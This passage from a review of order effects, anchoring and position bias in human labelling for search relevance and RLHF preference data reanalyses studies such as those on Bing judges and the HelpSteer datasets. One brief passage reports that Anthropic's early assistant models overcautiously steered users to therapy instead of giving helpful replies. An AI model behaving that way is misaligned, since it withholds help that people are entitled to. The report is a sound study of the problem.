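Beck and colleagues used the same labels to study item order. The 3,000 tweets came in 60 batches of 50. The order within each batch was randomised only once, so all 15 of its labellers saw the tweets in the same order. The share of tweets labelled hateful fell by 0.057 percentage points with each later position, and the share labelled offensive fell by 0.090 points. Beck and colleagues put the total drop over a batch at about 2.8 points for hate speech and 4.5 for offensive language. Their analysis covers 908 labellers and 44,550 judgements, slightly fewer than in the original paper.

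Beck and colleagues found no design in which the share rose, but the pattern across designs is hard to interpret. When each design was tested separately, the decline in hate-speech labels was statistically significant only under C and E, where the question about offensive language came first, which might suggest a carryover from one question to the other. But the decline in offensive-language labels was significant under A, B and C, which does not follow question order, and the significant slopes did not differ significantly from each other. Beck and colleagues lean towards fatigue or boredom as the explanation, since everyone had the same number of tweets to get through. Labellers might also have become better at telling rude tweets from hateful ones, or their standards might have shifted as they got used to unpleasant material.

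The shared order makes it impossible to tell which of these explanations is right. All 15 labellers read the fortieth tweet in a batch after the same 39 tweets. If few of them call it hateful, the tweet may be mild, the one before it may have been vicious, or the labellers may be tired. If the tweets were shuffled separately for each labeller, the same tweet would come fourth for one and fortieth for another, and would follow a vicious tweet for some and a mild one for others. An analyst could then compare the labels it received in each case to see whether its position or the preceding tweet affected them.

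The shared order also weakens the evidence for a trend. Each position in the order has only 60 tweets, one per batch. If the more hateful tweets happened to fall near the front, labellers would give fewer hate-speech labels later on even if order had no effect on them. The published standard errors match those calculated by treating all 44,550 labels as independent, but the 15 labels on each tweet are correlated. The agreement figures in *Annotation Sensitivity* imply a correlation of very roughly 0.3 between two hate-speech labels on the same tweet, and 0.45 between two offensive-language labels. These correlations more than double the standard errors. The hate-speech slope is then about 1.7 standard errors from zero instead of 3.8, and the offensive-language slope about 2 instead of 5.6.

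A decline under all five designs provides little reassurance, because all five showed the same tweets in the same positions. For the same reason, an analyst cannot separate the effect of a tweet's position from how hateful the tweet is. Beck and colleagues mention a failure of the randomisation as a possible explanation. A small decline remains plausible, but the estimate is much less certain than it first appears.

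Even a firm estimate would be hard to apply to preference pairs. A tired labeller can stop marking items as hateful, but a forced choice between two responses doesn't offer that option, so fatigue would have to show up in some other way, such as more clicks on the left-hand response or on the longer one. Labellers also often judge far more than 50 items, and the data can't show whether the trend continues, levels off or steepens beyond that point.

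### After many items and after one

The largest shift occurred in a part of the 2022 experiment where the researchers deliberately arranged the tweets. Labellers who started with milder tweets called a middle group of tweets hateful 51% of the time, compared with 33% for those who started with more hateful tweets. The researchers describe this contrast effect of 18 percentage points only as "some evidence" in their 2022 slides. A random order would rarely create such extreme conditions. If half of all tweets are very hateful, for instance, the seven tweets before a given tweet will all be very hateful less than 1% of the time.

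Search companies have a similar problem with the grades they use to test and train ranking software. They pay assessors to grade how relevant a document is to a query. Falk Scholer and colleagues (2013) varied the quality of the documents that assessors saw first. Assessors who began with poor documents gave later ones higher grades than assessors who began with many highly relevant documents. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), which looks for the same effect in language models, describes the quality of the early documents as a threshold for judging the rest.

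Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, studied the effect of the single preceding document and found mostly the opposite. They took 400 queries from the training data of the Bing search engine and picked three documents for each, one of which was the target. One group of 81 assessors graded the targets as Bad, Good or Perfect without seeing the other two documents. Two more groups graded each target straight after one of the other documents, a different one for each group. The study had 220 assessors in all. Three assessors in each group graded each document, and the study used the majority grade.

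Assessors were more likely to grade the target document Good after a document graded Good than when they saw the target alone. A Perfect document likewise shifted the next grade towards Perfect. A Bad document had the opposite effect, making a second Bad less likely.

The evidence is much stronger for Good documents than for Bad or Perfect ones. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far two distributions differ, was 80.5 for Good, 8.9 for Bad and 6.8 for Perfect. The paper reports p-values of 0.0028 for Bad and 0.0093 for Perfect, but these assume one degree of freedom. The test has two, as the paper states, because there are three grades. The correct p-values are 0.012 for Bad and 0.034 for Perfect.

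Part of the pull that Shokouhi and colleagues found may also come from differences in how generously assessors grade. They grouped the targets by the grade that the same assessor had just given to the preceding document, and a generous assessor will tend to grade both documents highly even if the first has no influence on the second. Sorting by grades from a separate group of assessors would have avoided this problem. Scholer's experiment is less exposed to it because the researchers chose which documents came first.

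Their second analysis, of six weeks of Bing search logs, has a similar weakness. It uses the time people spend on a page as a sign of whether the page satisfied them, and leaves out visits of 16 to 29 seconds as unclear. Among searchers who left the first page within 15 seconds, 44% left the second one just as quickly, compared with 18% of those who had stayed on the first for at least 30 seconds. The first page may have influenced how people treated the second, but the gap could also arise because some queries return only poor pages and some people read fast. Shokouhi and colleagues addressed the objection about poor pages by comparing the same pages when people clicked on them first and when they clicked on them second, and still found differences. They concede the objection about reading speed.

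Both results could be real. Shokouhi and colleagues suggest that a run of documents changes what an assessor expects of a relevant document, so the next one seems worse or better by comparison. A single document is too little to do that, but it may lead the assessor to expect the next one to be similar.

Several other findings fit this account. Labellers showed contrast in the 51% and 33% results, which followed a whole block of similar tweets. Mathur and colleagues looked at the one preceding translation and found that scores rose after a good one, which is assimilation. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), a labeller who rated texts on a scale from objective to subjective described contrast after "several subjective texts in a row". The labeller felt they had begun to look for signs of objectivity and had rated the next texts as more objective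 than they otherwise would have. The Bad documents are the exception, since a single one was enough to produce contrast in the next grade. Shokouhi and colleagues leave open how many items it takes for one effect to overtake the other.

### Why a correction formula can backfire

Adjusting scores after labels were collected in a bad order can increase the bias if the developer is wrong about the direction of the effect. For example, a developer who assumes that people score an item higher after a good one might subtract a little from every score that follows a good item. The opposite results from search labelling show that this assumption can be wrong.

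Suppose both effects act on scores from 0 to 100. An item's score rises by 0.1 points for every point the previous item was above the overall average, and falls by 0.3 points for every point the mean of the previous ten items was above it. If one item 20 points above average appears among otherwise average items, the next score rises by 2 points because of that item and falls by 0.6 because of the ten-item mean, so it ends up 1.4 points too high. After ten such items in a row, the next score rises by 2 points and falls by 6, so it ends up 4 points too low.

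An analyst who studies randomly ordered items and looks only at the item before each one will find the first pattern. The resulting formula will subtract 1.4 points after every item that good. After a run of ten such items, the score is already 4 points too low, and the correction makes it 5.4 points too low. Long runs are rare in shuffled data but common when a project sorts items by topic or by the model that wrote them, which is when someone is most likely to apply a correction.

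A formula that included both effects would do better, but it would require the true quality of the previous items. The analyst has only the same labeller's labels for those items, which were themselves influenced by still earlier items. Generous labellers also distort the calculation, because their runs of high scores look like assimilation. And a formula fitted to search results may not suit translations, let alone chatbot responses. Separate shuffles avoid most of these problems because they don't require anyone to know the direction of the effect.

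Errors like these can also affect systems built from the labels. In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) tested common biases in relevance judgements on three public document collections. Biases that the task design did not account for lowered the quality of the labels, distorted the ranking of search systems and harmed ranking software trained on the labels. Mathur and colleagues had expected sequence effects not to change the ranking of translation systems, but a bias towards one kind of document also favours any system that returns more documents of that kind.

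### When the machine goes first

Many projects now show labellers an answer before they have formed their own. In pre-labelling, the form displays a machine's suggestion and the labeller confirms or corrects it. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite several studies in which this was faster than starting from a blank form, but also evidence that labellers come to trust the suggestions too much and leave errors uncorrected. Survey respondents show the same pattern, tending to report that their answer from a previous round still applies when interviewers remind them of it.

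Showing labellers a machine's suggestion can make their labels more accurate and still do harm. Suppose that labellers working alone choose the better of two responses 85% of the time, and that a machine does so 90% of the time. Suppose also that labellers who see the machine's choice never overturn a correct suggestion but catch only 40% of the wrong ones. Their error rate falls from 15% to 6%, but all the remaining errors are ones the machine made.

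The advantage of suggestions disappears when several people label each pair. Three labellers with blank forms, each making independent mistakes, reach a wrong majority on 6.1% of pairs. Three labellers with suggestions do so on 6.5%, because all three see the same wrong suggestions. The group with suggestions will also agree more often, so a team that judges quality by agreement would prefer the worse labels.

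Shuffling the responses doesn't remove bias from a reward model's suggestion, because the suggestion moves with the response. Suppose people have no preference between bulleted and plain text, but the previous reward model favours bullets and its suggestion adds 0.4 to the score of whichever response it picks. Labellers then choose the bulleted response 60% of the time, whichever side of the screen it is on. The Seed1.5-VL pipeline could have this bias.

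Unlike most framing effects, this one is easy to measure. A project can hide the suggestion on a random tenth of its pairs. In the bullet example, 1,000 pairs without a suggestion would show a win rate of about 50%, give or take 1.6 points, compared with 60% for the rest. Reversing some suggestions would make the effect easier to detect but would produce some bad labels. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter call for experiments on what makes the effect stronger or weaker, such as pay, belief in the machine's authority or the wish to save effort. Without such experiments, a project has little basis for guessing how a suggestion that worked well for drawing boxes around cars will affect a judgement of which answer is kinder.

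Examples in the guidelines can act as anchors too. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter note that survey respondents tend to leave out unusual items when a question gives only common ones as examples, and that labellers sometimes rely too heavily on the examples in their instructions. This can make a model look better than it is. If labellers imitate the same few examples when creating both the training and test material, the test will be narrower than intended.

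### Measuring an order effect is not testing a shuffle

These experiments show that arrangement can change labels. Testing directly whether shuffling reduces the resulting error would mean comparing a shuffled group and a fixed-order group against some standard, and almost no one has done that. The 2022 study of tweets compared two deliberate orders, and Beck and colleagues used only random ones. Shokouhi and colleagues compared targets that followed another document with targets that assessors saw alone. Mathur and colleagues recommended a separate shuffle for each worker, but every worker in their data had the same order. Iuzzolino and colleagues came closest by comparing a mixed order with sorted ones, but their main outcome was trust in a classifier.

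One reason may be that researchers who collect labels rarely think about such biases. Draws and colleagues reviewed the relevant papers from the 2018 to 2020 meetings of HCOMP, a crowdsourcing conference, and found that these biases may often affect workers but that the papers typically did not consider them. Yet *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) found anchoring outside the laboratory, in large-scale search labelling.

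The lack of trials matters less for shuffling than it would for a training course, because part of the benefit of shuffling follows from arithmetic. But Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, who recommend random order, say it does not eliminate order effects. Only an experiment can show how much error remains. Shuffling may also change the judgements themselves. Scholer and colleagues advised showing assessors documents of several quality levels early on, so that they start with a balanced standard, and a random order does this only on average.

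Shuffling items separately for each labeller may add disagreement between labellers, which can mislead a project. Gailit and colleagues gave each labeller their 1,000 Estonian texts in a different random order, and the labellers' scores correlated only moderately, at 0.53 to 0.68. They suggest that the differing contexts may explain part of the disagreement.

Showing labellers items in the same order can raise their agreement by giving them the same bias, though the effect may be small. Suppose that the true quality of items has a standard deviation of 20 points, each labeller's noise has one of 15, and the effect of the preceding item has one of 5. Two labellers' scores will correlate at 0.65 if they see the same order and at 0.62 if they see separate shuffles. A manager who compared the two methods by agreement would therefore choose the shared order, which leaves more bias in the average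 score.

A trial with preference pairs would therefore need a standard other than agreement. One option is to have each person in a separate group judge only one pair, so that no earlier item can influence the judgement. Other labellers could then judge the same pairs in a sorted order, one shared random order or separate random orders, and researchers could compare each condition's average labels with the first group's. With 300 pairs and 15 labels per pair, the first group alone would need 4,500 people, which may be why projects shuffle items without testing whether this reduces bias.

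## Records and published procedures of large labelling operations

Companies that collect labels at scale rarely publish experiments on their own labellers, but they keep records. A search engine's logs can cover hundreds of thousands of judgements made during ordinary work, under the company's usual training and shuffling. These records can show which distortions remain despite those measures. They are much less useful for estimating how large the distortions would have been without them, because there is usually no untrained or unshuffled group for comparison.

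### Trained judges at Microsoft Bing

Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft analysed labels that Bing collected to measure the quality of its search results. The judges who assigned the labels read tens of pages of guidelines and examples, passed a qualifying test, and were regularly audited by comparing their scores with those of other judges and specialist auditors. Bing paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to rush. Within each session, the software randomly mixed the queries and web pages that were waiting for a label at the time.

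Most of the analysis uses several hundred thousand grades of web pages, from "bad" to "perfect", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The last two rows below come from other Bing tasks.

| Influence | Size of the effect |
|---|---|
| Hour of the day, in the judge's local time | From 3.8 points below average to 2.7 above |
| Day of the week | From 1.0 point below average to 1.2 above |
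| Time since the session began | +1.1 points per hour |
| Grades already given in the session | +0.013 points per grade |
| Earlier pages from the same website | +0.5 points per page |
| First grade of the session | Later grades more likely to match it |
| Left-hand side in a side-by-side comparison | 2% to 51% more preference |
| Number of different tasks in a day | 0.3% less accuracy per task |

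Differences between judges were larger than any of the effects on grades. After allowing for session length, judges' typical scores ranged from 7 to 79, and the middle half of judges spanned 13 points. The smaller effects still matter because Bing uses the grades to compare versions of its search engine, which usually differ by a few points at most. If judges graded the old version's pages in the small hours and the new version's pages in the early afternoon, the new version could gain up to 6.5 points. This can happen by accident because a new version may return ungraded pages, which judges then grade later than the rest.

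Shuffling within a session doesn't prevent drift between batches, because it only mixes pages that are waiting at the same moment. Thomas and colleagues recommend releasing the jobs for all versions together and having judges grade some pages in more than one batch to reveal any drift.

The researchers' model allowed for differences between judges, but the hourly averages may still reflect differences between the pages graded at 3 a.m. and those graded at noon. More convincing evidence comes from April 2021, when the score of one search component, which normally varied by about 0.1 from day to day, dropped by about 1.5 points almost overnight. The drop came mainly from judges in a few countries, and a major religious festival had just begun. When the team collected new labels, the score returned to normal. They can't prove that the festival was the cause, but the new labels suggest that the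 drop came from a change in judging.

Preference pairs are partly protected from swings in a labeller's mood. A labeller in a bad mood at 3 a.m. may think less of both responses and still choose the same one. The time of day affects her choice only if it changes her criteria, for example if she is too tired to check facts and judges by length instead.

The records show signs of tiredness. As a session went on, judges gave higher and less varied grades and spent less time on each. Thomas and colleagues think that judges were putting in less effort, since it is easier to assume that a page is good than to check, although the layout of the form may also have made good grades easier to click. Grades rose by an average of 1.1 points per hour worked, but this average combines a rise during the day with a fall overnight. Subtracting 1.1 points for every hour worked would therefore make the overnight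 grades less accurate.

The effect of familiarity would be harder to remove. Judges gave the fifth page from a website about two points more than the first, even though pages from the same site appeared in roughly random order. In preference data, a labeller might come to like one model's style after seeing it often. Shuffling would not prevent that, but showing each model equally often might make the comparison fairer.

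### Whether the first grade anchored the rest

To look for anchoring, Thomas and colleagues grouped more than 300,000 grades from almost 600 judges by the first grade the judge gave in each session. Each row below shows how common the later grades in those sessions were, relative to the average for all sessions.

| First grade | Bad | Fair | Good | Excellent | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.2% | −3.4% | −4.6% | −2.5% | −13.9% |
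| Fair | +6.8% | −6.9% | −0.2% | −3.2% | −18.1% |
| Good | −1.6% | −5.6% | +6.8% | −3.1% | −6.2% |
| Excellent | −1.5% | +5.8% | −4.6% | +4.7% | −8.6% |
| Perfect | −13.0% | +10.2% | +2.6% | +4.2% | +46.8% |

Every grade except "fair" was more common after a matching first grade. The 46.8% increase for "perfect" is relative to a small base. Every column sums to roughly zero, so the "average" is apparently the plain average of the five rows. Each row's grades must also add up to 100%, which is only possible if "perfect" made up about 2% of grades, so the increase was less than one percentage point in absolute terms.

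A mix of lenient and strict judges could produce the same pattern without any anchoring. Suppose half of the judges give "perfect" to 3% of pages and the other half to 0.4%, for an overall share of 1.7%. Sessions that start with "perfect" then come mostly from the lenient half, and "perfect" makes up 2.7% of their later grades, which is about the share the table implies for those sessions. Differences of this size are plausible because judges' typical scores range from 7 to 79.

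The table does not adjust for such differences. Thomas and colleagues do address the objection that a judge might happen to receive only good or only bad pages. To guard against this, they used busy periods, when judges were grading results for tens of thousands of queries from more than one ranking algorithm.

Two details suggest that leniency is not the whole explanation. "Fair" was rarest in the sessions that started with "fair", whereas stable habits would make each grade at least as common as usual in sessions that started with it. This could be chance, because judges seldom used "fair" and the table has no margins of error. The stronger evidence is that later grades became less likely to match the first. The second grade was the most likely to match, the third was less likely, and some time after the tenth the match rate had fallen to the level of chance. Leniency alone would have kept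 the rate steady, because a lenient judge is as lenient on the fortieth page as on the second.

So something temporary was probably happening, but the first grade need not have influenced the later ones directly. A judge's mood might drift over a session, or each grade might influence only the next one, so that the first grade's effect weakens at every step. The researchers could check the second possibility by comparing the fortieth grade with the forty-first. If those matched as often as the first and second, the first grade would have no special role. Leniency may still account for part of the table. By a rough calculation from its percentages, later grades matched the first at a rate less than two percentage points above chance, and a small lasting difference between judges could produce that without being obvious in a graph.

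A fairer test would compare the same judge's sessions that began with a "perfect" page against those that began with a "bad" one. Bing shuffles the pages, so the first page is largely random and the records may already contain the data for this test. The shuffle also limits the effect of anchoring, since each judge starts with a different page.

### Novices and experienced judges comparing two pages

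Thomas and colleagues measured left-side bias in two tests, both of which balanced the order. In the first, 1,000 untrained novices compared two pages of search results that were identical except that one had a white background and the other had a neon green background that made the text hard to read. Among the 500 people who saw the green page on the left, 32% said they preferred it, compared with 21% of those who saw it on the right. The "51%" in the summary of effects is the relative increase between these two figures.

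In the second test, experienced judges compared about 5,000 pairs of ordinary result pages. Each pair appeared ten times, five times in each order, which gave over 50,000 labels. Placing a page on the left increased preference for it by about 2%. If this is also a relative increase, it amounts to about one percentage point, which fits the reported test statistic.

Thomas and colleagues attribute the difference between the 11-point and 1-point biases to the judges, but the tests also used different material. The novices saw one peculiar pair, which may have made them suspect a trick or stop taking the question seriously, while the experienced judges' result was averaged over thousands of normal pairs. Experience also differs from training, because people who click left without looking are more likely to fail audits and lose access to the work. The experienced group might therefore have less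 bias even if no individual had improved. To separate these explanations, Bing would at least have to give both groups the same pairs.

Balancing the sides helps whatever the answer to that question is. Averaged over the two orders, 26.5% of the novices preferred the green page. The formula with a position term estimates that 26.1% would have preferred it without the position bias. Even an 11-point bias barely distorts the result when each page appears on the left in half the trials, as Thomas and colleagues recommend for all side-by-side comparisons.

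### The second response's lead in HelpSteer2-Preference

The public preference data closest to what AI developers use comes from NVIDIA. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes about 9,100 pairs of responses, most of them judged by at least three people. The second response won 41.6% of the pairs and the first won 36.5%, while the rest averaged out to a tie. With that many pairs, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.9 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 5.1-point gap.

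Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the labellers' preference for second responses. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, in which case the labellers were right to prefer them. Or the labellers may have had a recency bias, where the response they read last made a stronger impression.

Uneven placement of the models or a labeller preference for the second position could each produce the observed result. Excluding ties, the second response won 53.3% of the time. Suppose labellers ignore position and the stronger model wins 60% of its comparisons. The second response then wins 53.3% of the time if the stronger model is in second place for two-thirds of the pairs. The total would be the same if each model came second equally often and labellers picked the second response 53.3% of the time when the two were equally good.

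Other figures from the dataset don't settle whether the second response did better because of its position or its quality. Before choosing, labellers rated each response separately, and the second got the higher rating for helpfulness in 39.3% of pairs, compared with 33.9% for the first. The second responses may have been better, or labellers may have been more impressed by whichever response they read last. Most of the gap came from slight preferences, where the second response led by 18.5% to 14.8%. Both position bias and a small difference in quality should show up most in close calls.

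If the researchers had randomised the order of the responses and documented this, each model would have come second about half of the time. Its quality would then have helped both positions equally, so nearly all of the 5.1-point gap would have had to come from the labellers. Wang and colleagues consider uneven placement as a possible explanation, which suggests that they could not rely on random assignment.

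They could still find out which explanation is right by having people judge some pairs again with the responses swapped. If recency bias were the only cause, the response shown second would again win about 53% of the decided pairs. If the cause were uneven placement, it would win about 47%, because the weaker responses would now come second more often. With 1,000 decided pairs, the typical chance error is 1.6 percentage points, so the two explanations would be easy to tell apart.

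A position bias this small harms training mainly when placement was also uneven, because the labels then favour one model's style for appearing more often in the favoured position. If placement was random, the bias would barely weaken what the reward model learns. Uneven placement doesn't affect the labels if labellers ignored position.

For a type of reward model that reads both responses together, Wang and colleagues also added copies of the data with the responses swapped and the labels changed to match. This makes the model less likely to favour a position, but it doesn't correct for the labeller's own position bias. If a labeller chose a response because it came second, the swapped copy still records that response as better.

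### Later results by position

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports average preferences for a dataset more than four times as large. The scale runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The last column compares each average with its standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation from zero.

| Data | Pairs | Average preference | Standard errors from zero |
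|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | +0.030 | 2.0 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 4,918 | +0.023 | 0.8 |
| Code | 8,857 | −0.128 | 6.3 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | +0.042 | 2.2 |
| All four together | 40,476 | −0.003 | 0.3 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, for comparison | 9,125 | +0.065 | 3.6 |

The overall average is almost exactly zero because the code pairs' lean towards the first response offsets the other pairs' slight lean towards the second. Wang and colleagues call the position bias low because the averages are small compared with the standard deviation of about 2. Position does explain little of the variation between labels, but the lean in the code pairs is more than six standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

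A general recency bias can't explain a preference for the first response. Code labellers may have behaved differently because they needed software engineering experience and read the longest responses, and some may have tired before reaching the second one. Alternatively, responses from stronger models may have appeared first more often. Like its predecessor, the 2025 paper doesn't rule out either explanation.

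The 2026 studies of chatbot advertisements and of data analyses by AI agents avoided this problem by randomising the side on which each option appeared. However, these were evaluation projects, and their labellers and tasks differ from those that developers use to train a general assistant.

### What developers disclose about training

Developers have published more about how they choose and instruct labellers than about the order in which labellers see items. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI gave detailed instructions and regular feedback to labellers comparing summaries, and monitored how often the labellers agreed with the researchers. Monitoring agreement catches misunderstandings, but it also rewards labellers for sharing the researchers' biases.

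OpenAI released its labelling instructions for InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained to follow instructions. Lambert cites them as a popular example in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook. *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024), an article about making RLHF more pluralistic, describes a screening process that appears to be InstructGPT's. The process tested whether candidates could recognise offensive content, compare responses consistently and write sensitively about difficult subjects, and it asked them to assess their own ability to spot sensitive content. A consistency test can detect a labeller who always clicks left only if it repeats some pairs with the sides swapped.

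Anthropic gave its crowdworkers much lighter instructions for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022). According to Lambert, labellers held a conversation with the model and chose between two possible replies, with space for notes and a rating of the conversation. Some of the resulting models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to too much training for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, which they consider an intuitive result of how they collected the data. The models never learned how to give sophisticated replies to harmful requests after the first turn of a conversation. A larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. Shuffling the replies or training the labellers better would not have supplied the missing examples.

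NVIDIA has documented how it trained labellers for several datasets. About 200 people labelled the first, *HelpSteer* (2023), after an introductory course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. For the second, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used about 1,000 labellers. They reduced the number of responses per prompt from four to two to lower the mental effort, and had each labeller rate both responses one after the other, which they found made the ratings better calibrated.

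During the HelpSteer2 project, agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This rise can't be attributed to training alone. The team clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, but it also kept only the three ratings that agreed most, had at least two people review each one, and removed the work of labellers who consistently disagreed with others. A final filter then raised agreement to 0.791. Altogether, the team and the vendor discarded about half of the ratings.

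Filtering alone can increase agreement by that much. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement on the raw labels was 0.489. Keeping the three most similar labels for each pair and dropping pairs on which even those differed widely raised it to 0.843, and removing ties raised it to 0.878. So one can't tell from the kappa figures for HelpSteer2 how much clearer guidelines contributed.

Filtering for agreement can also increase the effect of a shared bias on the dataset. Suppose that two responses are equally good, everyone sees them in the same order, and each labeller picks the second 60% of the time. The majority of three labellers will pick it about 65% of the time. A filter that removes the dissenting label from each pair makes the labellers look more reliable, although their bias has not changed.

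### Guidelines that create a preference

The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines rank four criteria: following the instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. Under these guidelines, labellers should search the internet when unsure of a fact, and prefer the shorter response when two are tied in every other respect. The tie rule gives undecided labellers a reason other than position to choose a response, and it works against the tendency to reward length. Labellers with a slight preference still chose the second response more often than the first, which may reflect position bias that the rule didn't remove.

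Under the same guidelines, labellers should prefer better formatting even when the prompt doesn't specify a format. A reward model trained on these labels may therefore learn to score lists and tables higher, as its developers intended. Under other guidelines, an analyst might call the same tendency a bias. Someone therefore has to decide which preferences are legitimate before claiming that training labellers "reduces bias".

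D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest*, compare RLHF to survey research, because it collects and combines people's judgements, and to content moderation, because it determines which outputs a system permits. They critically read OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation since 2017, focusing on how developers select and instruct raters. Raters are told in advance what counts as good behaviour, and developers then filter out or merge their disagreements. They conclude that RLHF falls short of survey standards on several points, including whether the questions measure what they should and which population the raters represent. They also find current disclosures too limited for outsiders to evaluate whether a deployed system reflects plural values.

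Their argument is a reason to doubt that better-trained labellers give truer labels. A survey researcher who told respondents what to answer would get excellent agreement but learn nothing about public opinion. The objection is weaker when the developer wants labels that follow an expert standard, such as whether code is correct, than when the developer presents the labels as what people prefer.

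Training can change how labellers use the scale. In HelpSteer3-Preference, labellers hired through Scale AI mostly chose "better", while those hired through another vendor, Translated, gave more hedged answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its labellers, explicitly or not, to make stronger judgements. But Scale AI also supplied the labels for HelpSteer2-Preference, and those were hedged. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from an older collection of user conversations, so the responses differed less. But the code prompts came from the same collection, and their labels were not hedged. The two explanations may both be partly right, but separating their effects would require assigning labellers at random to different instructions.

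### What the records leave out

Later researchers can look for order effects only if the dataset includes the order. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often have timestamps but don't reliably identify the labeller. The datasets usually don't show what the labeller saw earlier, how long she had been working or when she took breaks, and they usually lack detailed logs of who received which task. Thomas and colleagues had most of this information for Bing, and needed it to measure the effects of fatigue, familiarity and the first grade.

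Draws and colleagues suggest including their checklist in a dataset's documentation, with a discussion of how each bias may have affected the labels. The checklist adapts one that Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony wrote for business decisions. Each question covers one bias. Examples include whether workers can see other people's verdicts, whether an earlier item could serve as a reference point, and whether pay gives workers a reason to favour one answer. Draws and colleagues point out that the checklist doesn't yet recommend ways to measure or reduce each bias.

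Three experts applied the checklist to each of 27 HCOMP papers, and the majority verdict counted. They could not rule out anchoring in 22 of the papers, and in 25 some eye-catching but irrelevant detail might have influenced workers. These two counts are upper limits, because they include papers where a bias was possible but not shown. Only eight papers discussed any of the biases the experts had identified. That count is more informative, though it covers a single conference and predates the boom in preference data.

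### Changes without a control group

Draws and colleagues also tried the checklist on their own project. In a pilot, 109 crowdworkers rated how strongly search results supported or opposed one side of a debate, such as whether zoos should exist. Workers whose first rating was more supportive tended to give more supportive ratings afterwards, with a correlation of 0.31. The team then replaced ambiguous search results with clearly opinionated ones, required workers to have a better track record, recruited from more countries and extended the study from two topics to nine. The correlation fell to 0.04, and agreement between workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.21 to 0.79.

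The drop in correlation from 0.31 to 0.04 looks like a success, but several changes happened at once. Clear-cut results are easier to agree on, whoever rates them. The first correlation may also have had little to do with anchoring. Each worker saw only one topic, so if the results about zoos were more supportive than those about social networks, first and later ratings would have been correlated anyway. The drop could also be partly chance, because the second round had only 56 workers, which makes its correlation uncertain by roughly 0.27 in either direction.

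Bing's records have the opposite limitation, since they include no data from before the labellers were prepared. They show that grades still varied with the hour despite guidelines, a test, audits and shuffled items, so a training course alone may not solve the problem. Thomas and colleagues could only assume that less-trained workers would show larger effects. The size of the hourly swing without that preparation is unknown, and it might have been 7 points or 20.

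Shuffling the two responses is easier to evaluate than training, because a random order creates its own comparison groups, provided the project records it.

To test training, a developer has to create trained and untrained groups deliberately, but the usual way of buying labels makes this fairly cheap. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weekly batches, with the first weeks serving partly to calibrate the work. The vendor could train a randomly chosen half of the labellers after the first batch and the rest after the third. The untrained half would then be a control group for the second and third batches. Both halves would need to judge some of the same pairs, with the left and right responses swapped for half of the labellers in each group. The vendor would also have to deliver the labels it normally filters out, because filtering could remove most of the untrained group's errors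 before anyone counted them.

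## Repeated and swapped judgements in preference data

A project with no untrained or unshuffled group can still compare each labeller with herself. She judges the same item twice, with a change that shouldn't matter, such as the day, the wording or the side of the screen. If her answer changes, something other than the item affected at least one of the judgements.

### What a second judgement can reveal

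Ghafouri and colleagues describe four such checks:

| Check | What changes between the judgements | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Only the time | The labeller has no settled view |
| Framing | The wording, but not the meaning | She forms her view from whatever the wording brings to mind |
| Order | Which response comes first | Position bias or low effort |
| Cross-item | The item, within one area of values | She has no coherent position, or an unsettled one |

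Judging a pair twice can only reveal an influence that differs between the two judgements. Swapping the sides exposes a labeller who always clicks left, but not one who always picks the bulleted response.

Random error also changes answers, and it can hide a weak bias. If two responses are equally good, a first-position pull of b = 0.4 gives the first one a 60% chance of being chosen. A labeller who has forgotten her earlier choice will pick the same response again 52% of the time if the order stays the same and 48% of the time if it is reversed. A project would need thousands of repeats to detect that difference, but only a few hundred single judgements with recorded positions to detect the 60–40 split. Repeats are therefore inefficient for measuring position bias and more useful for measuring influences that random order doesn't vary, such as wording.

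On a rating scale, the number of changed answers depends heavily on noise. If each rating has random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, two ratings of the same item will differ by at least 15 points 29% of the time, even without bias. Researchers have to check whether the changes tend to go in one direction to find systematic error.

### Similar prompts in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. The first is from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, in which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated each response with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number to avoid anchoring. The second is from *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate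 how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100.

Neither dataset was designed to test consistency, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They paired prompts rated by the same person if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a labeller's ratings. Kirk and colleagues recommend treating scores within 5 to 10 points of each other as ties, based partly on how people rated duplicated responses.

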